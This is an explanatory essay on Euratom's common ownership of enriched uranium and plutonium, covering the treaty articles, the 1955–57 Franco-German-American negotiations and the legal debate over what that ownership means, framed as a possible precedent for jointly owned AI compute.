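# Euratom's Ownership of Nuclear Materials and Its Supply Agency, and What They Suggest for Shared AI Compute

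## What is Euratom, and which nuclear materials does it govern?

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is an international organisation for developing civil nuclear energy in Europe. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed its founding treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1958. In the preamble, they declared that "only a common effort undertaken without delay" could produce results worthy of their countries' abilities (*Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 1957, from CVCE, an online archive of European integration). Euratom now has the same members as the European Union and shares its institutions, but it remains a separate legal entity.

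The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use on its members' territory. Its Supply Agency has an option to buy nuclear materials that its members produce, and a contract to supply a Community user is valid only if the Agency concludes it. Governments have seldom given a common body ownership of a material with so much industrial and military value, so Euratom's experience is relevant to the newer idea that allied states might jointly own AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

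### Reactor fuel, bomb material and the treaty's categories

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in mass. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Uranium-235 is the useful isotope because it readily sustains a chain reaction, in which a nucleus splits, releasing energy and neutrons, and the neutrons split further nuclei. A reactor keeps this reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it multiply until the device blows itself apart.

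Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers typically want around 90 per cent. Enrichment, the process that raises this share, uses the same kind of machine for both. A plant that has enriched uranium to 4 per cent has already done roughly two-thirds of the separation work needed for weapon-grade uranium, because most of the effort goes into removing the bulk of the uranium-238 early on.

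Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. It hardly occurs in nature, but uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which splits as readily as uranium-235. Operators can chemically separate the plutonium from used fuel, and the separated plutonium can be used in new fuel or in weapons.

Article 197 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sorts these substances into three categories. Ores are rocks that contain extractable uranium or thorium. Source material is natural uranium, thorium, or depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Special fissile material is plutonium-239, enriched uranium, uranium-233 (which reactors can breed from thorium), and any substance that contains one of them. The Agency's supply rules apply to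 all three categories, but Community ownership applies only to special fissile material. Article 91 leaves ownership of everything else to national law.

Uranium changes from source material to special fissile material once it is enriched, meaning that its proportion of uranium-235 exceeds the natural one by any amount. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* reserves the term "highly enriched uranium" for uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. Euratom's ownership rule has no such threshold, so ordinary power-station fuel and weapon-grade uranium belong to the same legal category.

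### One batch of uranium, from mine to spent fuel

Suppose a utility in the Community buys ten tonnes of uranium from a Canadian mine. Canada was the largest source for European utilities in 2025, with Kazakhstan close behind, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. A mill near the mine crushes the ore and leaches out a uranium concentrate. Because the concentrate comes from outside the Community, the Agency has to conclude the purchase contract. The utility can still own the concentrate outright, because it is source material.

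A conversion plant next turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. The uranium still has its natural mix of isotopes, and the utility still owns it.

The gas then goes to an enrichment plant, say in the Netherlands, where fast-spinning centrifuges separate the slightly lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Two streams come out, one richer in uranium-235 and one poorer. If the plant aims for fuel at 4.5 per cent and leaves 0.25 per cent in the residue, the quantity of fuel follows from the fact that the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out:

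product = feed × (natural share − residue share) ÷ (product share − residue share)
= 10 × (0.711 − 0.25) ÷ (4.5 − 0.25) ≈ 1.1 tonnes

Those 1.1 tonnes become Community property without anyone signing a transfer or moving the material, because Article 86 gives the Community title to special fissile material as soon as someone produces it in a member state. The other 8.9 tonnes are depleted uranium, which is source material, so their ownership does not change. The Community has therefore acquired about a ninth of the original ten tonnes by weight, but more than two-thirds of the uranium-235.

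When the Community becomes the owner depends on where the uranium is enriched. If the utility had sent its uranium to an American plant, the Community would have become the owner when the enriched product entered its territory. If a Korean utility had sent its own uranium to the Dutch plant and taken the product home, the Community would never have owned it, because Article 75 exempts such foreign orders from the ownership chapter, though they remain subject to inspection.

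A fabrication plant presses the enriched uranium into pellets and seals them in metal rods. The utility then burns the fuel in its reactor over several years. The utility needs no separate permission from the Community to burn the fuel, because Article 87 gives lawful holders an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and health.

When the fuel comes out, roughly 1 per cent of it is plutonium, or about ten kilograms from this batch. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about six kilograms, although the mix of isotopes in power-station plutonium makes a weapon harder to design. The Community owns this plutonium too, although it had no part in making it. If a reactor runs on natural uranium, as France's first power reactors did, the operator may own the fuel that goes in, because it is source material. The Community first acquires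 title when plutonium forms inside the reactor.

The utility can store the spent fuel or send it to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves it and separates the plutonium and the remaining uranium. Much of the separated plutonium has not been used. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the world's declared civil stock of it at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024. About 146 tonnes of that were under inspection by Euratom or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

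The Community owns only material subject to its safeguards. Article 84 excludes from those safeguards any material, including weapons material, that a state is specially processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment, so the Community does not own it.

### The institutions and their tasks

The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, adopts the main rules and approves agreements with other countries. The Commission is the executive. It proposes rules to the Council, employs the inspectors and represents the Community in court. The Court of Justice hears appeals against the acts of both. The parliamentary Assembly, now the European Parliament, could dismiss the Commission. Euratom had its own Commission until 1967, when the member states merged it with the executives of their two other communities. The European Commission now fills that role.

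Euratom's Council and Commission have power over firms as well as governments. In *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom* (1961), Mathijsen, a legal adviser to Euratom writing in a personal capacity, stressed that their rules could directly bind persons and enterprises. He saw some features of a federal state in this structure. He also acknowledged that legal authority did not guarantee speed. The Commission arranged in July 1959 to take over the research centre at Ispra in northern Italy, but had to wait a year for the Italian parliament to ratify the agreement.

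The Supply Agency has its own legal personality and finances, but the Commission appoints its director-general, gives it directives and can veto its decisions. The Agency began operating on 1 June 1960, more than two years after the treaty came into force.

Article 2 of the treaty gives the Community eight tasks. Several, such as research, health standards and a common market in nuclear equipment, matter little for ownership, but three are central to it.

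The Community must ensure that all users receive "a regular and equitable supply of ores and nuclear fuels", and the Euratom Supply Agency still uses similar wording in its mission statement. Equitable here means equal access. Article 52 forbids practices that would secure a privileged position for certain users, and the Agency may not treat buyers differently because of how they plan to use the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions.

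Another is safeguards, the accounting and inspections the Commission uses to check that nobody diverts material from its intended use. Operators describe their installations to the Commission and keep records of their stocks. Inspectors have a right of access to places, data and people, and compare the records with what they find. If an operator or a government resists, the Commission can ask the President of the Court for an order, which must be issued within three days. Penalties for firms range from a warning to the withdrawal of their nuclear material. Monthly reporting began in June 1959, and the first inspections followed early in 1960. The rules have changed several times since, most recently when the European Commission (2025) replaced its 2005 regulation with one that applies from 6 July 2025.

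Euratom's inspectors compare the actual use of nuclear materials with their declared use and check compliance with the supply rules, a system Mathijsen called a "conformity-control". The treaty contains no general ban on military use for the inspectors to enforce. But a foreign supplier can insist on peaceful use, and if the Community has accepted that condition in an agreement, the Commission must ensure that users respect it.

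The remaining task is to "exercise the right of ownership" over special fissile material. The drafters stated that the supply task serves users and that the safeguards task is meant to prevent diversion, but they gave no purpose for ownership.

### Why public ownership looked normal in 1957

They may have thought that it needed no explanation. Mathijsen recalled that private ownership of nuclear material "seemed unacceptable" during the treaty negotiations, and he added that governments owned such material in all other countries, "even in the United States". He was plainly right about the United States, but he offered no survey to support the wider claim.

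In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress made all plutonium and enriched uranium under American jurisdiction the property of the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency. Anyone who already owned some was to receive compensation. Researchers and doctors could hold material with the agency's permission, but they could not own it or hold enough to build a bomb. Private parties could still own natural uranium under licence. Eleven years later, Euratom's founders drew the line between public and private property at much the same point, and they too separated title from possession.

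Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* but kept the fuel under government title, which it declared "essential to the common defense and security". An electricity company could build and own a licensed reactor, but the government lent it the fuel and charged for its use. Every licence had to provide that the United States kept title at all times, that the government could take the material back in a war or national emergency, and that no user could construct a weapon.

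American practice changed within a decade. On 26 August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), which allowed companies to own reactor fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that compulsory federal ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The act ended the government's title to material it held only because of the ownership rule, but not to material it had acquired in other ways. The change was gradual for power companies, since under the U.S. Code the Atomic Energy Commission could supply their reactors only by sale after 1970, and their existing leases had to end by 30 June 1973.

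In 1964 the U.S. Congress gave up the government's title to nuclear material, but Section 20 of the act preserved its existing authority to regulate the material and to attach safeguards to exports. A single state with full power to license the firms on its soil turned out not to need ownership. The Euratom treaty kept its ownership chapter, which is still in force.

The two systems were only partly alike even before 1964. The American government made most of the material in its own plants, decided who could have it and charged commercial users for it. Euratom received legal title but had no plants of its own and no stockpile to distribute. In the example above, the utility orders, pays for, stores and burns the uranium, and Euratom may never take possession of it. Mathijsen, whose job was to advise Euratom on its ownership rights, questioned in print what those rights could mean "when all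 the attributes of property belong to others".

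## Why did the founding governments agree to common ownership?

France and the United States pressed for common ownership of nuclear fuel, and West Germany resisted it until the last weeks of the treaty negotiations. In February 1957 the German government accepted common ownership in return for a clause that let lawful holders use the material without limit. That exchange led to Mathijsen's puzzle of an owner without the attributes of ownership.

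### What France, West Germany and Monnet wanted

In August 1954 the French parliament rejected the European Defence Community, a plan to merge the armies of the Six, and supporters of European unity began to look for a less contentious field. Jean Monnet, the French official who ran the European Coal and Steel Community, the first common institution of the Six, chose nuclear energy, where few companies yet had established interests to protect. According to Loth's *60 Years ago*, Monnet hoped nuclear power would reduce Europe's dependence on imported oil. He also wanted a common authority to supervise civil nuclear work in West Germany, which became legal there only when the Allied occupation statute lapsed.

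France had the most advanced nuclear programme of the Six, though Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, puts it at about a tenth the size of the British programme and a hundredth the size of the American one. France's reactors produced plutonium, but it had no enrichment plant. When it asked Britain for the technology, the British answered in February 1955 that American opposition ruled out a deal. A month later the French national defence committee concluded that France could not carry out a full civil and military programme alone, and told the foreign minister to work for a European atomic organisation. French officials wanted partners to share the cost, but many also meant to keep France free to build a bomb.

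The French delegation argued that a common monopoly would give every user fair access to nuclear materials and allow control over their use. It added that without such control, the Americans would refuse to cooperate or would send their own inspectors. But CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* says that France above all wanted to prevent an independent German nuclear industry and to secure plentiful, cheap material for its own plants. France demanded preferential treatment late in the negotiations, which fits that reading.

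West Germany had no uranium deposits and was about ten years behind in research. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer agreed to nuclear cooperation with France in April 1955, without consulting German scientists or industry, because he thought it politically necessary. Much of his government disagreed. Ludwig Erhard, the economy minister, and most industrialists expected Euratom to impose French state direction on an economy that had recovered by relying on markets. They also thought American and British companies had far more to teach them than French ones. Franz Josef Strauss, who took charge of atomic affairs in October 1955, told American officials that without Britain, Euratom would consist of "five blinds and one half-blind", with France as the half-blind member.

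German officials objected to common ownership partly because an owner has a reason to inspect its property, and they feared that Euratom's inspectors would pass on secrets from German plants to French competitors. They also feared dependence, since only France and Belgium had known uranium deposits and a common monopoly might supply German users last. According to Skogmar, Strauss admitted in private that he also wanted to keep open the possibility of German nuclear weapons. Adenauer had promised in 1954 that West Germany would not make such weapons on its territory, but he had qualified the promise by referring to a legal doctrine that can release a state from its commitments when circumstances change.

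Monnet wanted to rule out that possibility for both countries. After leaving the Coal and Steel Community, he formed the Action Committee for the United States of Europe, which brought together about a hundred party and trade union leaders. On 18 January 1956 the committee called for a Community that would have a monopoly on buying nuclear fuel, own that fuel and serve only peaceful purposes. If a common body owned all the fuel and could release it only for peaceful use, no member would have material for a national bomb. The French government wanted the same ownership rule without the peaceful restriction. The main supporters of common ownership therefore wanted it for incompatible reasons, which may help to explain why the treaty's drafters never stated what it was for.

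### The Spaak Report's supply scheme

The foreign ministers of the Six met at Messina in June 1955 and set up a committee of experts under Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister. The committee studied atomic energy and a Common Market, a customs union covering the whole economy. An early draft on atomic energy provided for a supply agency with monopoly rights and left out military uses to avoid disturbing public opinion. The German delegation refused to vote for the draft.

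Adenauer broke the deadlock on 19 January 1956 by ordering his ministers not to let the talks fail. At the end of that month Guy Mollet, a Socialist who favoured both Euratom and the Common Market, became French prime minister. Erhard disliked the Common Market and Strauss disliked Euratom, so Adenauer offered his cabinet the two as a package. He also feared that France would take Euratom and then reject the Common Market. From then on, Germany could make a nuclear concession and expect a trade concession in return.

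The committee published its *Report of the Heads of Delegation to the Foreign Ministers* (1956), usually called the Spaak Report, on 21 April. Under its scheme, mines and plants in the Community would have to offer their output to Euratom first, and users would have to buy only from Euratom. All civil material would pass through Euratom, except supplies under existing agreements with other countries. At Germany's request, the committee added an exception that let buyers go to suppliers outside the Community if Euratom could not meet their demand.

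Belgium had its own worry about a monopoly, because its colony in the Congo contained some of the world's richest uranium. An Anglo-American purchasing body had contracted to buy about 90 per cent of the output, and Belgium received privileged access to nuclear technology in exchange. In March 1956 the Belgian senator Paul Struye warned that Belgium must under no circumstances lose these arrangements by joining Euratom, according to CVCE's list of negotiating documents. The United States agreed in July that Euratom could take over Belgium's rights and obligations if Belgium asked. Skogmar doubts that the offer had much influence, since uranium was becoming less scarce and the best Congolese ore had probably already gone to America and Britain.

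The French had asked for permanent Community title to nuclear materials, but the committee proposed leasing instead. De Geer (1956), in *European organisation in the field of atomic energy*, a report for the Council of Europe's assembly, described the plan in more detail. Euratom would keep title to highly enriched fuel and other especially dangerous materials and lease them out, and it would sell everything else to users who wished to buy. A utility could therefore have owned its ordinary reactor fuel outright, unlike under the later treaty. Loth writes that the Spaak Report left out ownership rights, which is true of the general title that France wanted but not of title to the most dangerous fuels.

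Inspection remained in dispute because France would not give up the option of making weapons. The Germans argued that inspectors should visit military plants as well as civil ones, because otherwise the French could study German technology while hiding their own by labelling it military. Just before the Spaak Report was published, the delegates removed every suggestion about military use. Spaak then proposed, in a letter to the other foreign ministers, that no member should test a bomb for five years, after which the members would vote on whether to restore the right to make weapons.

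### The enrichment plant and the American offer of fuel

France most wanted a common enrichment plant because its officials thought the country could not afford one alone. The Spaak Report recommended that Euratom build such a plant as soon as possible but provided no dedicated fund for it.

In December 1955 officials in the State Department's European bureau proposed that the United States share its enrichment technology with Europe and help finance a plant, perhaps in the Saar, a border region whose future France and Germany were then settling. They reasoned that if a common institution ran the plant under a treaty with the United States, Europe's enriched uranium would be under peaceful-use controls from the start. Gerard Smith, the department's adviser on atomic energy, objected that the United States would be giving up its monopoly on marketable enriched uranium. He also expected American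 fuel to be much cheaper than European fuel, because the weapons programme was already paying for the American plants. At a meeting in January 1956, members of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission rejected the idea entirely, and some mentioned France's interest in weapons.

President Dwight Eisenhower offered fuel instead, announcing on 22 February 1956 that the United States would make 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available for research and power programmes abroad.

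De Geer's figures show how much this weakened the case for a European plant. The Spaak committee's experts had estimated that a plant taking in about 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year would cost $290 million to $390 million, including its power station. It would need 500 to 600 megawatts of electricity and at least four years to build, and its fuel would probably cost considerably more than American or British fuel. If such a plant left 0.25 per cent of uranium-235 in its residue, as in the earlier example, it could extract about 4.6 tonnes of uranium-235 a year:

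1,000 × (0.711 − 0.25) ÷ 100 ≈ 4.6 tonnes

Eisenhower's 20 tonnes equalled more than four years of that output. He offered it to the whole non-communist world, but according to Skogmar, a study by the United States Atomic Energy Commission (1956) recommended in April that up to half of it be allowed to go to Euratom. The study also advised the government not to obstruct a European plant, though it did not propose sharing the technology.

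In November 1956 the commission published low export prices, the same as American users paid, and said it intended to keep them stable. Some Europeans suspected dumping. Early in 1957 the "three wise men", experts whom the Six had appointed to plan a nuclear power programme, advised against building an enrichment plant for the time being. By then only France still supported one.

Cheap American uranium removed the commercial argument for the plant, but it could not meet France's military needs because the United States sold fuel abroad only for peaceful use. The other five would have been paying for a plant whose main remaining advantage was that it could help France build a bomb. Skogmar doubts that the Germans would have paid anyway while France insisted on a military freedom that Germany lacked. The American offer gave the Germans a sound economic reason to refuse. France began a purely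 national project, and Euratom lost much of its appeal to the French government.

### The American memorandum of May 1956

Strauss visited Washington in mid-May 1956, partly to find out whether Germany could get American help without Euratom. According to records of his talks in the US Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955-1957* (1986), he called Monnet's plan for ownership and a purchasing monopoly absolutely unacceptable to the German cabinet and parliament. He would accept a European purchasing company and a central register of fuel, provided that members could still buy separately. He said he could tolerate a strong atomic authority if it belonged to a real European government, as the American commission belonged to the American one, but until Europe had such a government he wanted companies to stay free.

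John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, replied that Euratom need not be socialistic. Someone had to make sure plutonium from reactors was used only for peaceful purposes, and he thought one large, responsible organisation would do this better than many national ones.

A few days later, on 24 May, the State Department set out its position in a telegram to its embassies. American diplomats gave a closely similar memorandum to the six foreign ministries shortly before the ministers met in Venice. The department wrote that Euratom needed authority over fuel "as complete as if Euratom owned fuel". It also objected to the outlet for unserved buyers, which it thought undermined the central purpose of the project. The United States was ready to give a genuine common authority substantially more than it would give the members separately, but substantial cooperation might be difficult if Euratom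 failed on these points. Skogmar notes that the Americans attached a condition to their help only on this subject.

The Americans had political reasons as well as technical ones. They hoped above all to tie West Germany firmly to the West. They also saw a chance to establish safeguards in a region where nuclear industry would soon grow, and wanted to discourage new weapons programmes. Monnet and the American ambassador in Paris had warned that open opposition to a French bomb would wreck Euratom in France, so American diplomats took no official position on weapons.

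The wording in May did not strictly require ownership. On 12 June Walter Hallstein, the senior official in the German foreign ministry, told Dulles over dinner that Euratom should not own the fuel but should have all of an owner's controls. This was almost exactly the American formula, so a treaty with full controls but no common ownership might have satisfied the German and American governments that summer.

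By September the American position had hardened. State Department officials reported that Germany alone opposed common ownership and that the other five governments supported it. The five considered it technically necessary for airtight control and a test of whether each country would really share its resources. Mollet had committed himself to it before the French parliament in July.

On 30 September Dulles instructed James Conant, the American ambassador in Bonn, to raise the matter with Adenauer. Conant was to explain that even the United States, despite its commitment to private enterprise, kept this material in government hands because it was dangerous and had military value. Dulles wrote that Congress had reaffirmed the rule in 1954, so it was not a relic of the wartime programme. He added that American law barred transferring such material to Euratom unless Euratom could own it. The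 American example was a strong argument in 1956 because it answered the German complaint that public ownership meant socialism.

Strauss told Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official visiting Bonn, that German law would in practice make private owners mere custodians, subject to strict state supervision and severe penalties. He was offering private title while removing most of the owners' freedom, the reverse of what the treaty later did.

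When Conant saw Adenauer on 29 October, the chancellor agreed that it was rather absurd for Germans to oppose public ownership when the Americans practised it, and said he was ready to yield. He was more worried about French demands over the Common Market.

### Mollet and Adenauer make a deal

The ministers' meeting in Paris on 20 and 21 October had collapsed, mainly over a French demand for a shorter working week across the Common Market. Erhard wanted to abandon the talks and negotiate a wider free-trade area with Britain, but Adenauer decided to go to Paris himself. He had become anxious about American reliability that summer, after learning of a plan to reduce American troops in Europe. He kept to his decision even after Britain and France attacked Egypt to reverse its nationalisation of the Suez Canal.

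Adenauer met Mollet on 6 November 1956, while the United States and the Soviet Union were forcing Britain and France to stop their invasion of Egypt. A group of French and German experts worked out the terms during the visit, and the two leaders accepted them without further discussion. The next day Adenauer told both countries' delegations that the proposals were binding.

Adenauer accepted the principle of a purchasing monopoly. Mollet accepted that users could buy elsewhere if Euratom could not supply enough material or set unreasonable terms, which preserved the exception that the Americans had attacked in May. Adenauer agreed that the treaty would leave France free to do the research needed for a weapons test in four years' time, but he made no commitment to a common enrichment plant. He also gave up the demand for inspection of all military work, and the negotiators later exempted the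 defence sector entirely. French officials at Euratom could therefore inspect the whole German nuclear industry, while Germans could inspect only the part of the French programme that France classed as civil.

In exchange, Mollet promised to complete both treaties together, although his government had hoped to complete Euratom first. He also reduced the demand for common social standards in the Common Market to a vague declaration of intent, backed by possible protection for industries that suffered. Adenauer accepted an unequal nuclear arrangement and got the wider economic treaty his government considered more valuable.

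The deal left some supply questions open. On 13 and 14 December the French delegation asked for a guarantee that France would receive nuclear materials on preferential terms for ten years, to meet the needs of its current programme. This contradicted the principle of equal access, which France had given as a reason for the monopoly. The other five delegations objected, most strongly the Germans, who wanted to build up their own industry. The French delegates answered that common ownership and the monopoly were fundamental and non-negotiable.

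To end the impasse, the governments accepted exceptions for cases where Euratom's material was insufficient, too expensive or available only on terms different from the world market's. CVCE places this concession after the December clash, while Skogmar and Loth date its main elements to the November deal. The two leaders probably settled the principle, and their delegations then fought over the details. Loth also records a guarantee of priority supply for completed reactors and for enrichment plants built over the following seven years. This was less than a ten-year privilege granted to France by name, but France stood to gain most from it because its programme was the most advanced.

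### The Paris settlement of February 1957

Adenauer had told Conant in October that ownership would cause no difficulty, yet France and Germany kept arguing about it through January. He may have been saving the concession for the final bargain or have needed time to overcome opposition at home. On 1 February 1957, less than three weeks before the heads of government met, the conference secretariat was still analysing the conditions of ownership in its *Memorandum on the ownership of fissile material in Euratom* (1957).

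Spaak went to Washington early that month to check that nothing in the draft would obstruct American cooperation. Dulles told him that the United States would "certainly be happier" with common ownership but did not make it an absolute condition. This was milder than his message in September, when he had presented ownership as a legal requirement for transferring fuel. According to Loth, Monnet nevertheless persuaded Adenauer at the last moment that Europe could win American support for nuclear power only if the Community owned the material. Monnet was then working with the three wise men, who had just been in Washington to plan a reactor programme that would run on American fuel. A German refusal to accept common ownership would have put that programme at risk.

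The heads of government and foreign ministers met in Paris on 19 and 20 February. Adenauer accepted common ownership, and his partners accepted the two limits on it that are in the treaty. It applies only to special fissile material, and holders have an unlimited right to use and consume that material.

At the same meeting, Adenauer agreed to a Common Market investment fund of $581 million over five years for overseas territories. The fund was mainly a French demand, though the sum was less than half of what France had originally considered necessary. For Mollet, who needed votes in parliament, the fund probably mattered more than the exact powers of a fuel owner.

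By then, common ownership required little of German industry, since companies kept the use of their fuel and could buy elsewhere if Euratom served them badly. Germany conceded more on inspection, where it accepted a lower status than France. France secured Community ownership and kept its freedom to make weapons, but it had to pay for its own enrichment plant and accept a supply monopoly that let users buy elsewhere in some cases. Monnet got the ownership clause but not the commitment to peaceful use that had justified it, so the Community would own the fuel in German and French power stations but have no claim on the material in a French bomb.

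### How much the Americans decided

Skogmar treats the outcome as a bargain among three powers and considers the United States at least as important as France, Germany or Britain. He thinks agreement among Washington, Paris and Bonn on Euratom was probably a precondition for the Common Market. Loth mainly describes a crisis between France and Germany, which Adenauer and Mollet resolved under the pressure of Suez.

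Loth's emphasis fits most of the treaty. The Americans wanted Euratom completed without waiting for the Common Market, but Adenauer tied the two together. The Americans also favoured Spaak's moratorium on weapons and objected to the outlet for buyers, and they lost on both. Mollet and Adenauer decided these matters according to what each could get through his own cabinet and parliament. American diplomacy was not always consistent. In June 1956 the United States concluded separate nuclear agreements with France and Germany, and in October its representative to the Coal and Steel Community complained that such deals had made American promises to Euratom much less effective.

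Skogmar has the better case on both enrichment and ownership. American fuel undercut the common enrichment plant, and even in Loth's account, the prospect of American support finally persuaded Adenauer to accept common ownership. France had asked for common ownership from the start, but the Americans helped wear down West Germany, the only government that opposed it. Without the Americans, the Six might well have settled on Hallstein's proposal, which would have given the Community an owner's controls without legal ownership.

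Skogmar's central chapter rests largely on American diplomatic papers, which naturally put American officials at the centre, but they also contain evidence that Europeans were directing some of the pressure. Monnet repeatedly advised the Americans to stay out of sight in France while urging them to discourage German hopes of a separate deal. He and Franz Etzel, the German vice-president of the Coal and Steel Community's executive, had already lobbied Adenauer about ownership before Dulles sent his September message. Conant reported after the October meeting that he had been "forcing an open door". Monnet said that Heinrich von Brentano, the German foreign minister, had just asked for a clearer statement of American policy on Euratom. Brentano and Strauss were then on opposite sides of the ownership dispute in the German cabinet.

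## What can the Community do as owner when others hold and use the material?

The Euratom treaty left most of the benefits of ownership with the companies and governments that held the Community's material. The Community kept some control over who could acquire it and a claim to recover it if a holder sent it abroad without permission. Lawyers have disagreed since Euratom's first years about whether this amounts to ownership in the ordinary sense. A lot of money can depend on the answer when a company goes bankrupt, as a Brazilian firm with uranium stored in Germany found in 1995.

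### The six articles on ownership

The treaty's chapter on property consists of Articles 86 to 91. In the European Union's consolidated text, Article 86 gives the Community automatic title to special fissile material, except what a state has set aside for defence.

Article 87 gives holders the unlimited right of use and consumption that Germany had obtained in return for accepting common ownership. The right covers only material that has "properly come into" the holder's possession, so a thief could not rely on it, and presumably neither could a buyer who had evaded the Agency. The holder must also meet all its obligations under the treaty, not only those on safeguards, supply and health that the article mentions. Mathijsen, writing before the treaty had an official English text, translated the unlimited right as the "widest rights" of use, which describes the holder's position better.

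Articles 88 and 89 require the Agency to keep an account of what the Community and each holder owe one another for the material.

Article 90 allows the Council to adjust the Community's ownership rights "where new circumstances so require", without a new treaty. A member state or the Commission can ask for a change, but the Commission has to propose it, the European Parliament has to give an opinion, and every government in the Council has to agree. The six founding members could have used this procedure to let companies own their fuel, as the United States did in 1964.

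Under Article 91, national law governs the ownership of everything the Community does not own. A German utility can therefore own its reactor, its fuel store and its natural uranium under the German Civil Code, while the Community owns the enriched uranium inside the reactor.

### How the treaty divides an owner's rights

Lawyers often treat ownership as a bundle of rights that different people can hold. A landlord keeps title to a flat while a tenant possesses and uses it. The treaty divides the rights to enriched fuel at a power station in the Community roughly as follows.

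| Part of ownership | Who has it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Utility | The fuel stays at the utility's plant. |
| Use | Utility | It may burn the fuel, subject to the treaty's other rules. |
| Income | Utility | It sells the electricity and keeps any rise in the fuel's value. |
| Risk of loss | Utility | Article 89 puts any fall in value on the holder. |
| Sale | Neither alone | The utility needs the Agency to conclude the contract, and the Community has no general power to sell fuel that someone lawfully holds. |
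| Exclusion | Mainly the utility | It can keep others out, but has to admit inspectors. |
| Recovery | Community, in some cases | The utility's own right to reclaim fuel from a third party depends on disputed law. |

The utility has much more freedom than a tenant, who has to give the flat back. French civil law has an old rule for things that people cannot use without consuming them, such as money or grain. Someone with the right to use another person's grain may eat it, but must eventually return the same quantity or its value. The Euratom treaty also lets the user consume the material and provides for an account of its value, but it sets no date for returning anything.

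The Commission can withdraw nuclear material from a firm that breaks the safeguards rules, but this is a penalty rather than an owner's recovery of its property. According to Mathijsen, a national authority first verifies that the Commission's order is authentic, and the Commission can then have national bodies enforce it under their own law. The penalty applies to enriched uranium and also to natural uranium, which the Community does not own, so the Commission's strongest power to take material away from a firm does not depend on ownership.

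### The account for special fissile material

Under Article 88, the Agency keeps a "Special Fissile Materials Financial Account". When the Community becomes the owner of material that someone has produced or imported, the Agency must credit that person with its value. When the Community leaves material in someone's possession, the Agency must charge that person for it. For most fuel, the Agency makes both entries at once.

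As an illustration, suppose a utility imports enriched fuel worth €10 million:

| Event | Community owes the utility | Utility owes the Community |
|---|---|---|
| The Community becomes the owner of the fuel | €10 million | |
| The Community leaves the fuel with the utility | | €10 million |
| Balance | Nothing | Nothing |

The Community has acquired €10 million worth of fuel without paying for it, and the utility has given up title without losing the fuel.

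Suppose the market price falls, so the same fuel is worth €8 million. Under Article 89, changes in value must not cause the Community any gain or loss, so the utility bears the €2 million loss. If the utility then handed the fuel back, the Community would receive fuel worth €8 million and owe the utility €8 million. If the price had risen to €12 million, the Community would owe €12 million and the utility would have gained €2 million. If the utility burns the fuel, it uses up fuel it paid for, and neither side owes the other anything.

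The entries would not cancel if the Community supplied fuel from its own stock. The utility would owe the full €10 million, and the Community could demand payment at once. This part of the account fits the 1956 plans, in which Euratom would have bought fuel and leased or sold it to users. The Agency can also trade for itself, and under Article 89 it then has its own debits and credits, like any other company.

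It is unclear whether the Agency ever kept the account. Mathijsen, writing about a year after the Agency opened, described the account as a treaty requirement but gave no entries or balances. As long as utilities bought their own fuel, the balance would have been zero.

### Mathijsen's administrative ownership

Mathijsen concluded that the Community's property rights were "essentially, of an administrative nature". He thought they existed to support Euratom's public tasks and differed from ownership under civil law. He found it hard to say exactly what rights they gave the Community, but identified several practical effects.

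Mathijsen thought the most important consequence of ownership was that holders could not dispose of the material as they pleased. If someone transferred it outside the Community without authorisation, Euratom could demand it back as its owner. Inside the Community this right adds little, because a supply contract is invalid anyway unless the Agency concludes it. Abroad, where the Agency has no authority, a claim based on property might succeed where one based on Euratom's own rules would fail. Mathijsen cited no case in which Euratom had tried this. A foreign court would have to recognise a title created by a European treaty, perhaps against a buyer who had paid in good faith, and many legal systems protect such buyers.

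Ownership also shields the material from seizure. Under the protocol on the Community's privileges and immunities, no authority can seize Community property without permission from the Court of Justice. If a utility defaults on its debts, a creditor can get an ordinary court order against its office building or lorries, but needs the Court of Justice's permission to seize the fuel. This protects both the fuel supply and the inspectors' records from sudden disruption. It may also make the fuel less useful to the utility as collateral.

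Mathijsen developed his theory partly to solve a problem with leasing. Some lawyers initially thought that Article 86 prevented Euratom from importing leased fuel. A lessor keeps title to what it leases, so if the Community had to own the fuel, it would have to buy it. In 1961 buying cost more than leasing. Mathijsen argued that the drafters could not have intended to impose this extra cost. If the Community's title was only administrative, a foreign lessor could remain the owner under private law while Euratom held title for its own purposes.

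Mathijsen reasoned backwards from the result Euratom needed, and he admitted as much when he called his theory an economically satisfactory solution. The theory could still be right, because courts often avoid readings of a treaty that would defeat its purpose, and cheap fuel was one of Euratom's purposes. But the theory requires the same uranium to have two owners, so "property" in Article 86 has to mean something unusual.

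### The case for taking Article 86 literally

On a literal reading of the Euratom Treaty, the Community is the sole owner. A utility that buys enriched uranium gets the right to use it under Article 87 but does not own it.

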